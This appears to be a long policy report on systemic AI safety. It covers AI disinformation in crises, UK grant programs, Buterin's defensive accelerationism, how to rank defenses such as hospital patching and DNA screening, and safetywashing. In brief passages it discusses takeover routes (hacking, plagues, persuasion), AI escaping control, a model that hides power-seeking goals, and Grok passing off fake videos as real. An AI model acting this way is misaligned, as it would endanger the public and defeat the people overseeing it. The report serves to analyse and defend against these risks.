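The best-documented results come from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which studied AI-generated disinformation in crises. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) explains that crises leave gaps in what people know, which others can fill with false claims to cause confusion or violence.

*Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives early findings on AI-generated content during the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Most of this content exaggerated one side's military strength. Iran's supreme leader posted an AI-generated picture of missile strikes that received over 6 million views. Israel's foreign minister shared an AI-generated video that made the bombing of a Tehran prison look precise, when the real attack had killed civilians. Chatbots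 made the confusion worse. Grok, X's built-in chatbot, kept describing fake videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities as genuine while people there were looking for safe areas.

A second finding concerns social media users who may have meant to help. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of a person it wanted to identify, and users ran them through AI tools that sharpen images. These tools generate the missing detail, and in many cases they wrongly changed the shape of the person's face or the shirt. Anyone who searched for the face in a sharpened picture could have accused the wrong person.

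CETaS had promised its full report for early 2026, and a report on the same subject came out in February. According to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026), the researchers interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated incident. They counted at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-enabled information threats played a role. They recommended that the government set thresholds for responding to such threats, and that chatbots show prominent warnings when users ask about ongoing events.

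The evidence shows that the problem exists in many countries, but it is much weaker on how much harm AI adds, since false rumors also spread in crises without it. Stockwell cites an analysis of the riots that followed the 2024 murders in Southport, England, which found that violent xenophobic AI material was three times more likely to be viewed than non-synthetic content. Views are a better measure of influence than a count of crises, but people who see such material don't necessarily join a riot.

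The evidence for remedies is also thin, as Stockwell acknowledges. One promising example is a fact-checking chatbot in the Taiwanese messaging app LINE, which handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. That figure shows demand for the service, but not whether people believed the answers.

As of November 25, 2026, more than a year and a half after the awards, AISI's *Blog* listed no post that brought the funded projects' results together. Other funded teams may have published results in journals or on their own sites.

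### No visible second phase

The same list includes no call for second-phase grants. A September 2025 update to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024), an article on an AI auditing company's site, states that the government had confirmed another £4 million to £4.5 million. The update is doubtful because it also describes first-phase projects on deepfakes in elections, and none of the 20 titles mentions elections.

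AISI opened another program, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025, a month before it announced the 20 awards. AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project, so the fund does not provide the larger grants that applicants had been led to expect. It also covers the security of models themselves. A government funding package in October 2026 put new money into defenses against AI risks, but the first 20 projects still have no published way to get a larger grant after a promising pilot.

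A second phase matters because small exploratory grants are mainly a way to find out which ideas deserve more money. Suppose, with invented figures, that two of 20 ideas are good, and that each good idea prevents £10 million of harm if someone develops it with a £1 million grant. A funder that spends £6 million developing six untested ideas will pick 0.6 good ones on average and prevent £6 million of harm. A funder that spends £4 million on pilots of all 20 and £2 million developing the two good ones will prevent £20 million. If it stops after the pilots, it will prevent only whatever harm they prevent by themselves. Real pilots are less reliable at identifying good ideas, which narrows the advantage, but the reason for running them still holds.

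### The institute's own research

AISI also set up a Societal Resilience Team to study how people use AI and advise the government on the risks. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* (July 2025) lists four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical services, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system.

AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a study with the Bank of England, tracks 177,436 public tools that let AI agents read files, browse the web or make payments. It reports that tools for taking action, rather than only reading or analyzing information, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months. The number of tool packages that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

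A regulator can use these figures to see where exposure is growing before anything has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence of actual use, since a download doesn't show that an agent ever moved money. Tools for software and other IT work made up 90% of downloads, so finance is still a small share.

In *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement experts to test whether models would help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Most models behaved safely, but AISI warned that determined criminals could still use models with weaker safeguards or hide their purpose over a long conversation. The tests covered only text, while many newer scams use fake voices and video.

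The fraud study tests models for harmful behavior, which AISI had classed as model safety in its guide for applicants. This overlap with systemic safety is hard to avoid, because a bank can't decide how to protect its customers from AI-assisted scams without knowing what the models will do.

### What a funder would need to measure

AISI's main criteria for success in the first phase were finding promising directions for larger grants and forming a shared understanding of systemic AI safety. These are sensible aims for a new field, but a program could achieve both without improving safety.

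To judge a project's effect on safety, a funder would have to find out how its results affected the people it was meant to protect. For the chatbot warnings that CETaS recommended, it would first check whether companies adopted them, then whether users who saw a warning believed fewer false claims than similar users who didn't. It would also need to check for side effects, such as users doubting true answers. For example, a warning might cut belief in false answers from 40% to 30% but also cut belief in true answers from 80% to 65%. If nine in ten of the chatbot's answers were true, users would believe one fewer false claim and 13.5 fewer true ones per 100 answers. In an emergency, that could easily do more harm than good, and a study that measured only belief in false claims would not detect it.

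The funder would also need to know what would have happened without the grant. The Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise take place, but applicants have a strong incentive to say this whether or not it is true. A better check is to follow up the 62 teams that reached the panel but were not funded. If most of them did the work anyway with other money, the grants produced less additional research than the list of funded projects suggests.

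That comparison would favor the winners, because the panel and AISI chose them on merit. Drawing lots at the final stage among proposals of about equal quality would make it fairer, although 20 grants are too few for a precise answer. If 12 of 20 funded projects and 8 of 20 similar unfunded ones led to a tool that somebody used, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points. A funder of this size would therefore learn more by carefully testing a few of the resulting tools than by calculating a success rate for the whole program.

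## Deciding which defenses society should build first

The first British grants for systemic AI safety paid mostly for exploratory research. Governments and companies have since started paying for usable defenses, such as earlier detection of disease outbreaks. They can't build every defense at once. Money spent this year on securing hospital computers, for example, isn't available to help stop someone from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus.

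### Buterin's case for building defenses

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, gave this kind of building a name and a philosophy in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The essay appeared in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that delaying technology is very harmful, but he argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead technology in the right direction. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments acted together under the Montreal Protocol.

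Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that people should deliberately develop technologies that favor defense faster than those that favor attack. Buterin sorted the defenses into four kinds:

| Kind of defense | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of essentials |
| Biological | Natural and artificial pandemics | Air filters, early detection, vaccines that many countries can make |
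| Cyber | Attackers whom everyone recognizes as attackers | Security chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs |
| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who is attacking | Fact-checking notes, scam warnings, prediction markets |

The last two differ in how easily people agree on who is in the wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that a hacker who empties a stranger's account is an attacker, but people often disagree about whether a political post is misleading. Buterin therefore likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows a correction only if users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

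None of these defenses has to be perfect, because several partial ones can work together. In a follow-up, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagined a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear masks when a detector beeps and stay home when they test positive. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let *R*₀ be the number of people each patient would infect without any defenses, *f* the share of infections that filters prevent, *c* the share of people who follow the advice, and *e* the share of their infections that the advice prevents:

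*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *c* × *e*)

An outbreak shrinks when *R* is below 1. If *R*₀ is 3, filters that prevent 40% of infections lower *R* to 1.8. Advice that prevents 80% of infections among the 60% of people who follow it lowers *R* to 1.56 on its own. The outbreak would still grow with either defense alone, but together they lower *R* to 0.94.

### Why decentralization matters to Buterin

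Buterin distrusts plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme and opaque power. He fears that a few people using AI to analyze surveillance data could control a whole country and leave opponents nowhere to hide. He ran nine social media polls asking whether people would rather have one organization monopolize advanced AI or have everyone wait ten more years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small and reached only people who chose to answer, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

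Buterin also believes that good defenses make intrusive government less necessary. If a country can produce a vaccine quickly, it has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease. His favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with power spread among its cantons. The pattern is plausible, but many mountainous countries have had harsh governments, so easy defense is at most one of the conditions for freedom.

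### What Buterin would do if defense is not enough

Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the hard case for d/acc. In 2023 Buterin thought that someone would eventually build it unless a world government watched every small group with a computer, and that people using tools by hand could not compete with it. He proposed that people merge with AI gradually, starting with software that asks for human feedback at every step, then connecting computers directly to their brains, and perhaps eventually uploading their minds.

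That would take decades, and the criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be that much time. Some AI safety researchers expected AI to match human abilities within about three years and to become superintelligent three years after that. So in 2025 he proposed two ways to slow AI development.

The milder one is legal liability. Users would pay for harm they cause with AI, and so would the companies that develop or offer it, because many users couldn't afford to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin also suggested holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over during a catastrophic attack. A hospital would then have a strong reason to secure its servers, but a poor hospital might have to pay damages with money meant for patients.

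If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures would authorize either every machine or none, so no government could exempt its own military. However, the plan would give each of the three bodies the power to stop most of the world's AI, which conflicts with his distrust of central power.

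Buterin called both measures stopgaps, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The delay is meant to allow time to finish the defenses.

### Speeding up, slowing down and adapting

Buterin acknowledges that d/acc is partly a new name for an older idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the order in which technologies arrive matters. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into a principle for funders, regulators and companies. They start with the example of clean energy, where governments have favored technologies that replace more harmful ones. Similarly, a funder could speed up technologies that reduce the risks of other technologies or serve as safer substitutes for them, and delay those that add risk.

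In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ask how to reduce harm once an AI ability has spread to a given extent. They divide the possible measures into avoiding, defending against and remedying harmful uses.

The three approaches lead to different plans for the same danger. Suppose AI models are becoming good enough to help an amateur make a deadly virus. Sandbrink and colleagues would have funders speed up vaccines and delay the riskiest biological AI tools. Buterin would build air filters and publish vaccine designs that anyone can use. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme would include criminal penalties to help avoid the harm by deterring people from trying, DNA suppliers that refuse dangerous orders to defend against it, and treatment for the sick to remedy it.

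The choice between them depends on how far the ability has spread. Holding back a tool is most useful before its release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so after its release most remaining options are forms of adaptation. But Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that changing the order in which technologies arrive can still help late in the spread of a harmful one, because a vaccine that arrives two years earlier is useful even if the dangerous tool is already widespread.

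### Five questions for ranking defenses

None of these frameworks puts particular defenses in order. A government could do so by asking five questions about each one:

1. **What harm does it address?** This includes how much damage an attack would do and how much of that damage the defense would prevent.
2. **How soon will AI make the harm likely?** The answer matters only in comparison with the time the defense takes to build. If a danger is one year away and the defense takes three years, people will be unprotected for two years however quickly the work begins.
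3. **Does the defense also help attackers?** A program that finds software flaws does, while an air filter doesn't.
4. **Who will deploy it?** A defense that needs thousands of organizations to act is harder to complete than one that needs ten, and some defenses are almost useless until nearly everyone takes part.
5. **Who pays?** If the people who pay are not the people it protects, someone has to pass a law or offer a subsidy.

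People answer the first question badly when they consider one project at a time. Buterin cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds, whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. A panel asked what hospital security is worth could be just as insensitive to scale. To avoid this problem when funding open-source software, Buterin proposes asking a human jury narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributes more to a particular result and by how much. AI models then estimate the answers for thousands of other pairs, and the organizers give the most weight to the models that agree best with the jury. A ministry with 30 possible defenses could simply have its experts compare them in pairs.

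### Patching hospitals and screening DNA orders

Two very different defenses illustrate the questions. Hospitals install patches for known flaws in their software, and companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Buterin noted in 2023 that someone can design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days.

| Question | Patching hospital software | Screening DNA orders |
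|---|---|---|
| Harm | Canceled operations, stolen records, some deaths | A pandemic that could kill millions |
| How soon | Now | Perhaps within months or years |
| Help to attackers | A published patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares versions | A published list of banned sequences shows what to look for |
| Who deploys it | Each hospital and its equipment makers | Nearly every DNA supplier in the world |
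| Who pays | Hospitals, which also benefit | Suppliers, although the benefit goes to everyone else |

The two cases differ most in who deploys the defense. A hospital that patches its software protects itself even if no other hospital does, so patching 80% of hospitals gives about 80% of the benefit. But a would-be attacker whose DNA order is refused can try another supplier. If a share *c* of suppliers screen perfectly and the attacker tries *k* of them at random, the chance that all of them refuse is *c*ᵏ.

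| Share taking part | Hospitals protected | DNA attackers stopped if they try one supplier | DNA attackers stopped if they try five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Voluntary screening by half the industry would therefore do very little to stop a persistent attacker. It would help much more if suppliers reported every suspicious order and the police acted before the attacker could try again, because the second-to-last column would then apply instead of the last.

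Some invented costs can reverse the ranking of the two programs. Suppose attacks on hospitals do £200 million of damage a year, and patching would prevent 30% of it. Suppose also that a deliberate pandemic has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost £500 billion, and that half of the people who might cause one would need to order DNA.

| Program | Expected damage prevented per year |
|---|---|
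| Patching hospital software | £60 million |
| DNA screening by 90% of suppliers, five tries | £148 million |
| DNA screening by 50% of suppliers, five tries | £8 million |
| DNA screening by 50% of suppliers, one try | £125 million |
| DNA screening by 90% of suppliers, five tries, but a 0.01% chance of a pandemic | £15 million |

Nobody can tell from experience whether the yearly chance of such a pandemic is 0.1% or 0.01%, and that difference alone is enough to reverse the order. The formula also overstates the value of screening, because an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will buy from one of them. That is a good argument for making screening a legal requirement in every country with a DNA industry. Such a law would conflict with Buterin's preference for decentralized defenses, although it would need to control only a few companies and not the public.

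A sensible government would start on both. A screening law would take little money but a lot of negotiation, so officials should begin at once even though the benefit is uncertain. Hospitals need money and staff now. Much of that money should go to spare equipment and technicians rather than to finding more flaws, because hospitals often can't restart a machine that is in use or change its software without the manufacturer's approval.

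Hospitals also need to prepare for failures of the AI they use themselves. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A hospital that relies on a model to schedule operations needs a way to keep working when the model fails, which software patches can't provide.

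### What governments and scientists have adopted

International scientific opinion has moved toward building defenses. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, which lists priorities for AI safety research, had three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition, by Casper, Mindermann and others, added a fourth part on societal resilience.

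The contributors gave the growing number of incidents as the reason, since these show that prevention alone is not working well enough. Attackers have used AI in cyberattacks, and people have used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The contributors also estimated that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability measured, and noted that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

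The new part covers three kinds of work. The first is monitoring how AI spreads, for example by tracing harmful models to their origin or labeling AI-generated pictures. The second is preparation for incidents, including shared reports, faster patches for critical infrastructure and DNA screening. The third is infrastructure for AI agents, such as identity credentials that show who is responsible for an agent's actions.

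Science is no longer the main obstacle to several of these defenses. The contributors thought that labels for AI-generated content were held back mostly because companies had not agreed on standards and built them into their products. They also observed that a society gets better at handling disruption with practice but has few chances to practice, so managing today's cyberattacks is partly practice for worse ones.

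The Singapore Consensus doesn't specify what to build first, however. Its contributors disagreed about how to rank their priorities, and they left out policy research, including most questions about who should pay.

Britain has gone further toward building defenses. On October 12, 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that it would extend its pilots of AI cyberdefense and explore changes to a cybersecurity bill to better protect hospitals and utilities, including against AI systems that escape human control. Officials were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. They were also considering how organizations should report near misses. The AI Security Institute was testing the latest models. Apart from the pilots and the tests, most of these measures had yet to be developed.

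The largest sum came 12 days later. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), a new independent nonprofit will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its first aims are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Both would also help against natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if no one ever used AI to make a virus. These first aims don't include DNA screening, which might stop an attack before anyone fell ill.

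The companies' share is in kind. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Credits can help design a vaccine but can't pay for a clinical trial or a freezer. They also make the lab depend on two companies whose models are among the sources of the risk.

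### Resilience funds and the claim of neglect

Philanthropists funded such defenses before the word "resilience" became popular. In 2021, Buterin's circle received a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, which led to two organizations. CryptoRelief first responded to India's COVID-19 emergency, then turned to long-term medical research. Balvi funds air filtration, disease detection and vaccines, and requires its projects to be open source. Startups have also joined in, and 80,000 Hours mentioned a program for founders, "def/acc at EF", on its podcast, where it also interviewed Buterin.

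The sums have since become much larger. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The foundation's original pledge also covered health research, so the amount for defenses against AI is probably well below $25 billion. Woollaston also reports that British web searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. A label that popular will attract projects that have little to do with resilience, which makes the five questions more useful.

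In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs a broad set of defenses in addition to aligning the models. They also think that people and organizations change more slowly than AI does, and that this slower change will set the pace of AI's effects.

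The claim that resilience is neglected is more convincing if it means that few people are changing the institutions that have to use the defenses. Donors have pledged $25 billion, so it is hard to say that they neglect it. Kapoor and colleagues note, for example, that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. The same delay would affect an AI-designed vaccine in a pandemic. The AI Biosecurity Lab plans to work on this problem with Britain's medicines regulator, a modest part of its plan that may matter as much as the computing credits.

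If institutions change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, they will also build defenses slowly, while a criminal with an open-weight model needs nobody's approval. Kapoor and colleagues have an interest in calling resilience neglected, because they were announcing a research organization that will work on it, but others share their view.

### Can defenses hold against much more capable AI?

The defenses might fail. Buterin named three ways an AI system could take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. He matched each with a kind of defense, but an attacker needs to get past only one. If each defense had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one failed would be 27%. A superintelligent system might also find a fourth way that nobody had considered.

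Past successes offer little reassurance about AI, because people repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up city air after years of visible damage, and an AI catastrophe might not allow a second attempt. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, go further, arguing that society can no longer reliably absorb the shocks of new technology. In their view, people find destructive uses for an invention sooner than constructive ones because destroying is easier than building.

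Their general rule is plausible, but some defenses don't have to keep up with each new attack. An air filter removes a virus whether the virus evolved naturally or an AI system designed it, and a hospital with paper records and spare generators can keep treating patients after many kinds of cyberattack. Defenses also help against the less capable systems and human criminals that are likely to cause trouble first. They might also force a stronger system to act more slowly or more openly, which would give people a better chance to notice it and shut it down.

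These replies justify building defenses but not relying on them alone. Buterin accepted this when he added liability and a pause to his plan. If superintelligence is only a few years away, defenses that take a decade to build will arrive too late, and efforts to align AI or delay it become more important.

### Could resilience excuse unsafe releases?

A company could also use society's defenses as an excuse. It might argue that hospitals are now well protected and vaccines are quicker to make, so it can safely release a model that it would otherwise have kept back. If defenses prevent a share *r* of the damage from each harmful release, they stop being an improvement once the number of such releases has grown by more than this:

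Break-even increase = *r* / (1 − *r*)

Twice as many harmful releases would cancel out defenses that prevent half the damage, and five times as many would cancel out defenses that prevent 80%.

Most supporters of resilience reject the excuse. Casper and Mindermann describe resilience as a complement to prevention, and Kapoor and colleagues include alignment among their defenses. When Britain's AI minister announced the October measures, he told developers they should "not release the system" if they can't adequately control the risks. But his warning isn't binding, and a company under pressure from rivals may decide that its control is adequate.

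A regulator could let developers count only defenses that are already in place when they argue that a release is safe. A vaccine program that will be ready in three years wouldn't count, and neither would a patch that hospitals haven't installed. This would be better than giving up on resilience, because a society can't choose which models a foreign developer publishes and so needs defenses even if every company at home is careful.

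## Judging whether this work counts as AI safety research

A company that uses society's defenses to excuse a risky release can also cite its own work on those defenses as proof that it cares about safety. Suppose it employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 40 work on alignment and 60 build a security product for sale. If the company starts calling the product team "safety", its safety staff grows from 4% to 10% of its researchers, although nobody is doing anything new.

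Grants also depend on the label. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, paid for systemic safety and alignment from separate funds. People who want to reduce AI risk choose jobs partly by what an employer calls the work. The public may worry less if it hears that a company does a lot of safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted the concern that safety research creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. In 2022 they were more concerned about the many companies with no safety team, but they told researchers to stay alert to this risk.

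### The case against the label

A skeptic would say that this work is not AI safety, just as a lock on a nuclear plant's gate is not reactor design. Suppose all of it succeeds, so that every server is patched, ministers get accurate forecasts, and AI agents keep their contracts. A company could still train a very capable model that seeks power and hides it. The patches would not change the model's goals, and the forecasts would not tell engineers how to fix it.

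Much of the work would also happen anyway. Security firms sell detectors because customers want them, and AI companies sell tools that scan code. Forecasting tournaments already attract many bots. A researcher who leaves alignment for one of these fields may only take a job that someone else would have filled.

The category is also very wide. Hendrycks and Mazeika matched areas of safety research to the terms of the risk equation. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard from the model itself. Systemic safety can lower all three, so it is hard to think of a useful technology that couldn't qualify. For example, a spare generator makes a hospital less vulnerable to an AI-assisted cyberattack.

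Woodside and Hendrycks introduced this part of their agenda as using AI for "furthering longtermist or EA goals", and added that the work also affects factors that contribute to existential risk from AI. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.) Skeptics could fairly conclude that AI safety was only one of the reasons for choosing these projects.

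### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named the practice of presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had promoted systemic safety two years earlier, worked on the paper.

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. It combined each model's scores into one number, chosen to capture as much of the difference between the models as possible. It then checked whether models with a higher number also did better on safety tests. These are some of the correlations, with the safety scores arranged so that higher always means safer:

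| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing what is ethical | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting human-written tricks to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

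For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore improve its scores on the first three safety tests just by training a bigger model. About half of the safety tests had this problem. The last row shows the opposite danger, since more capable models contained more information that an attacker could use.

Ren and colleagues blamed habit and incentives, saying that readers tend to assume anything from a safety team is about safety, companies like to report flattering scores, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. They also criticized Google DeepMind for reporting a set of questions as a safety measure when the people who created the questions had meant them only as a comparison for their real test of bias.

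A correlation across models may have other causes, such as richer developers spending more on both general ability and safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for avoiding misconceptions was still about 70% in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The models are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

A safety property can still matter even if it improves with general ability. Ren and colleagues argued that such a property will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow. They did not test intrusion detection, crisis forecasting or ways of getting agents to cooperate, so their results don't show that systemic safety is safetywashing.

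One of their results does bear directly on forecasting. When they compared chat models on a test of general knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, because the score reflects both calibration and knowledge. Suppose one model is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time, while another is 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.21, where lower is better) only because it knows more.

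Ren and colleagues recommended measuring calibration error alone, which had only a 20% correlation with accuracy. This measure suits calibration research better than government forecasting, where knowledge also matters. For forecasting, it is fairer to compare a system with the same model given a simple prompt. But Ren and colleagues warned that researchers often abandon such rules once a score becomes popular, so funders would have to insist on this comparison.

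### If no hands are safe

Woodside and Hendrycks list objections to their own proposals. The most radical is that cyberdefense is "just realpolitik", because it assumes that AI is much safer in the right hands. If a powerful system is about equally dangerous whoever has it, keeping it from thieves achieves little. Ren and colleagues quote a blunter version in their list of dubious arguments. In that version, everyone dies if any group creates AI with human-level general intelligence, so "the outcome is the same no matter which group creates it".

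Some arithmetic shows how much the objection has to assume. Let *p* be the chance that a powerful system causes a catastrophe, whoever runs it. If a thief runs a second copy and the two outcomes are independent, then:

Risk added by the theft = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The theft adds 25 percentage points if *p* is 50%, but only 1 point if *p* is 99%. So even if a copy is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, security is pointless only if catastrophe is nearly certain, or so unlikely that neither copy matters much.

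Two copies of one model would probably share any bad goals, which lowers the risk that theft adds. If the copies always succeeded or failed together, theft would add no risk. But a thief can remove safeguards that the owner kept, and a stolen model can help someone make a virus even if it is still under human control. Today's models are therefore still worth protecting, though the objection is a good reason not to rely on security against misaligned superintelligence.

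Another objection on their list is that if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, then a third world war isn't either, so preventing cyberattacks that might start one does little for humanity's survival. This objection works only for someone who cares about nothing but existential risk. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be well worth preventing, whether or not the work is called AI safety research.

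### The case for the label

Supporters can argue that this work counts as safety research because someone could steal or misdirect even a well-aligned model. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that stealing a powerful system could be as simple as copying and pasting. Even if researchers solved alignment and the great powers agreed not to build destructive AI, one malicious person with a copy could do massive harm.

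The skeptic's story about the power-seeking model also involves institutional decisions, since managers decided to train the model and officials may have to decide whether to shut it down. Studies of complex accidents show how much such decisions matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that people in a crisis use whatever ideas and tools are already available, which is a reason to develop those ideas and tools beforehand.

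Another argument is that outside defenses add a layer of protection when alignment fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment fails in 10% of cases and that, without other defenses, every failure leads to disaster. Defenses that prevent half of those disasters would cut the risk to 5%, as would halving the rate of alignment failures. If the defenses are cheaper, it makes sense to start with them.

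This shows that a second layer is useful, but not that safety funders should pay for it. Police forces are also a layer, and nobody expects an alignment fund to support them. Supporters also need to show that others won't do the work. They can show this for some projects, because markets mostly protect people who pay. The volunteer who maintains the image library has no security budget, and customers harmed by price-fixing agents have no say in how sellers build those agents.

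### Four questions for a single project

The skeptics are right about some projects and the supporters about others. It is more useful to ask four questions about a particular project than to argue about the whole field:

1. **Does it reduce a hazard that AI creates or worsens?** Without this question, the spare generator and almost everything else would qualify.
2. **Would it happen without safety funding?** If so, the money buys little, however good the project is.
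3. **Does it help safety more than capability?** A team should be able to show a gain that a better model alone would not have brought.
4. **Could anyone observe it failing?** If not, the team can claim success whatever happens.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet addresses some of the same issues. Six of its fifteen questions are about the balance between safety and capability, but none is about whether a company would pay for the work anyway. That omission matters more now that security and forecasting are commercial fields.

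Three projects from earlier sections show how the answers can differ. AIDA is the group of AI agents that investigates security alarms. The 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues searches the news and forecasts events. CoopEval tests whether repeated interactions, contracts and other arrangements lead AI agents to cooperate.

| Question | AIDA | Halawi and colleagues' forecaster | CoopEval |
|---|---|---|---|
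| A hazard that AI creates or worsens? | Yes, when attackers use AI | Only in part | Yes |
| Likely without safety funding? | Very likely | Likely for common events, less so for rare disasters | Less likely |
| Helps safety more than capability? | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |
| Could anyone observe failure? | In recorded attacks, but not reliably in live ones | For common events, but not for rare disasters | In the games, but not for outsiders |

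AIDA does well except on funding. It runs on an existing model, so it doesn't make AI more capable, but security companies have a strong incentive to build something like it. If such a tool would prevent £10 million of damage but has a 90% chance of being built without a grant, the grant prevents only £1 million of damage on average. A cooperation project that would prevent £3 million of damage and has a 20% chance of happening anyway would be a better use of the money, because funding it would prevent £2.4 million on average.

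The case for the forecaster is weakest on the question about hazards, because leaders misread their rivals long before AI existed. AI may worsen the problem by speeding up attacks or spreading false reports, but a team would have to explain how its forecasts address those effects. The answer on capability is also mixed, because the news search leaves the model unchanged but the extra training might improve it at other tasks.

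CoopEval studies a problem that exists only because people use AI agents, and it changes the rules of the game instead of the model. Its results suggest that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative. But better contracts could make agents more profitable and speed up their spread. The games also included no outsiders whom collusion could harm.

The four answers shouldn't be added into a score, because they affect different decisions. A project that doesn't reduce any hazard from AI shouldn't be called AI safety research. If companies will do the work anyway, it may still count as AI safety research without deserving a grant. If nobody could tell whether the project had failed, a funder should ask for a better test before funding more of it.

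### What experts said in 2025

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) reported how researchers would rank technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated sub-areas from 1 to 5.

A high importance rating meant solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. A high tractability rating meant an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Of 105 sub-areas, 76 had enough ratings to be ranked.

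Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25. The sub-areas closest to systemic safety were spread widely. The last three rows are the whole category that the survey called "cooperative AI and mechanism design". (Mechanism design means writing rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result.) The number of raters is in parentheses:

| Sub-area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
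|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | 17 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
| Monitoring, threat detection and incident response | 33 | 3.86 (7) | 3.71 (7) | 14.33 |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 11.25 |
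| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 57 | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 11.20 |
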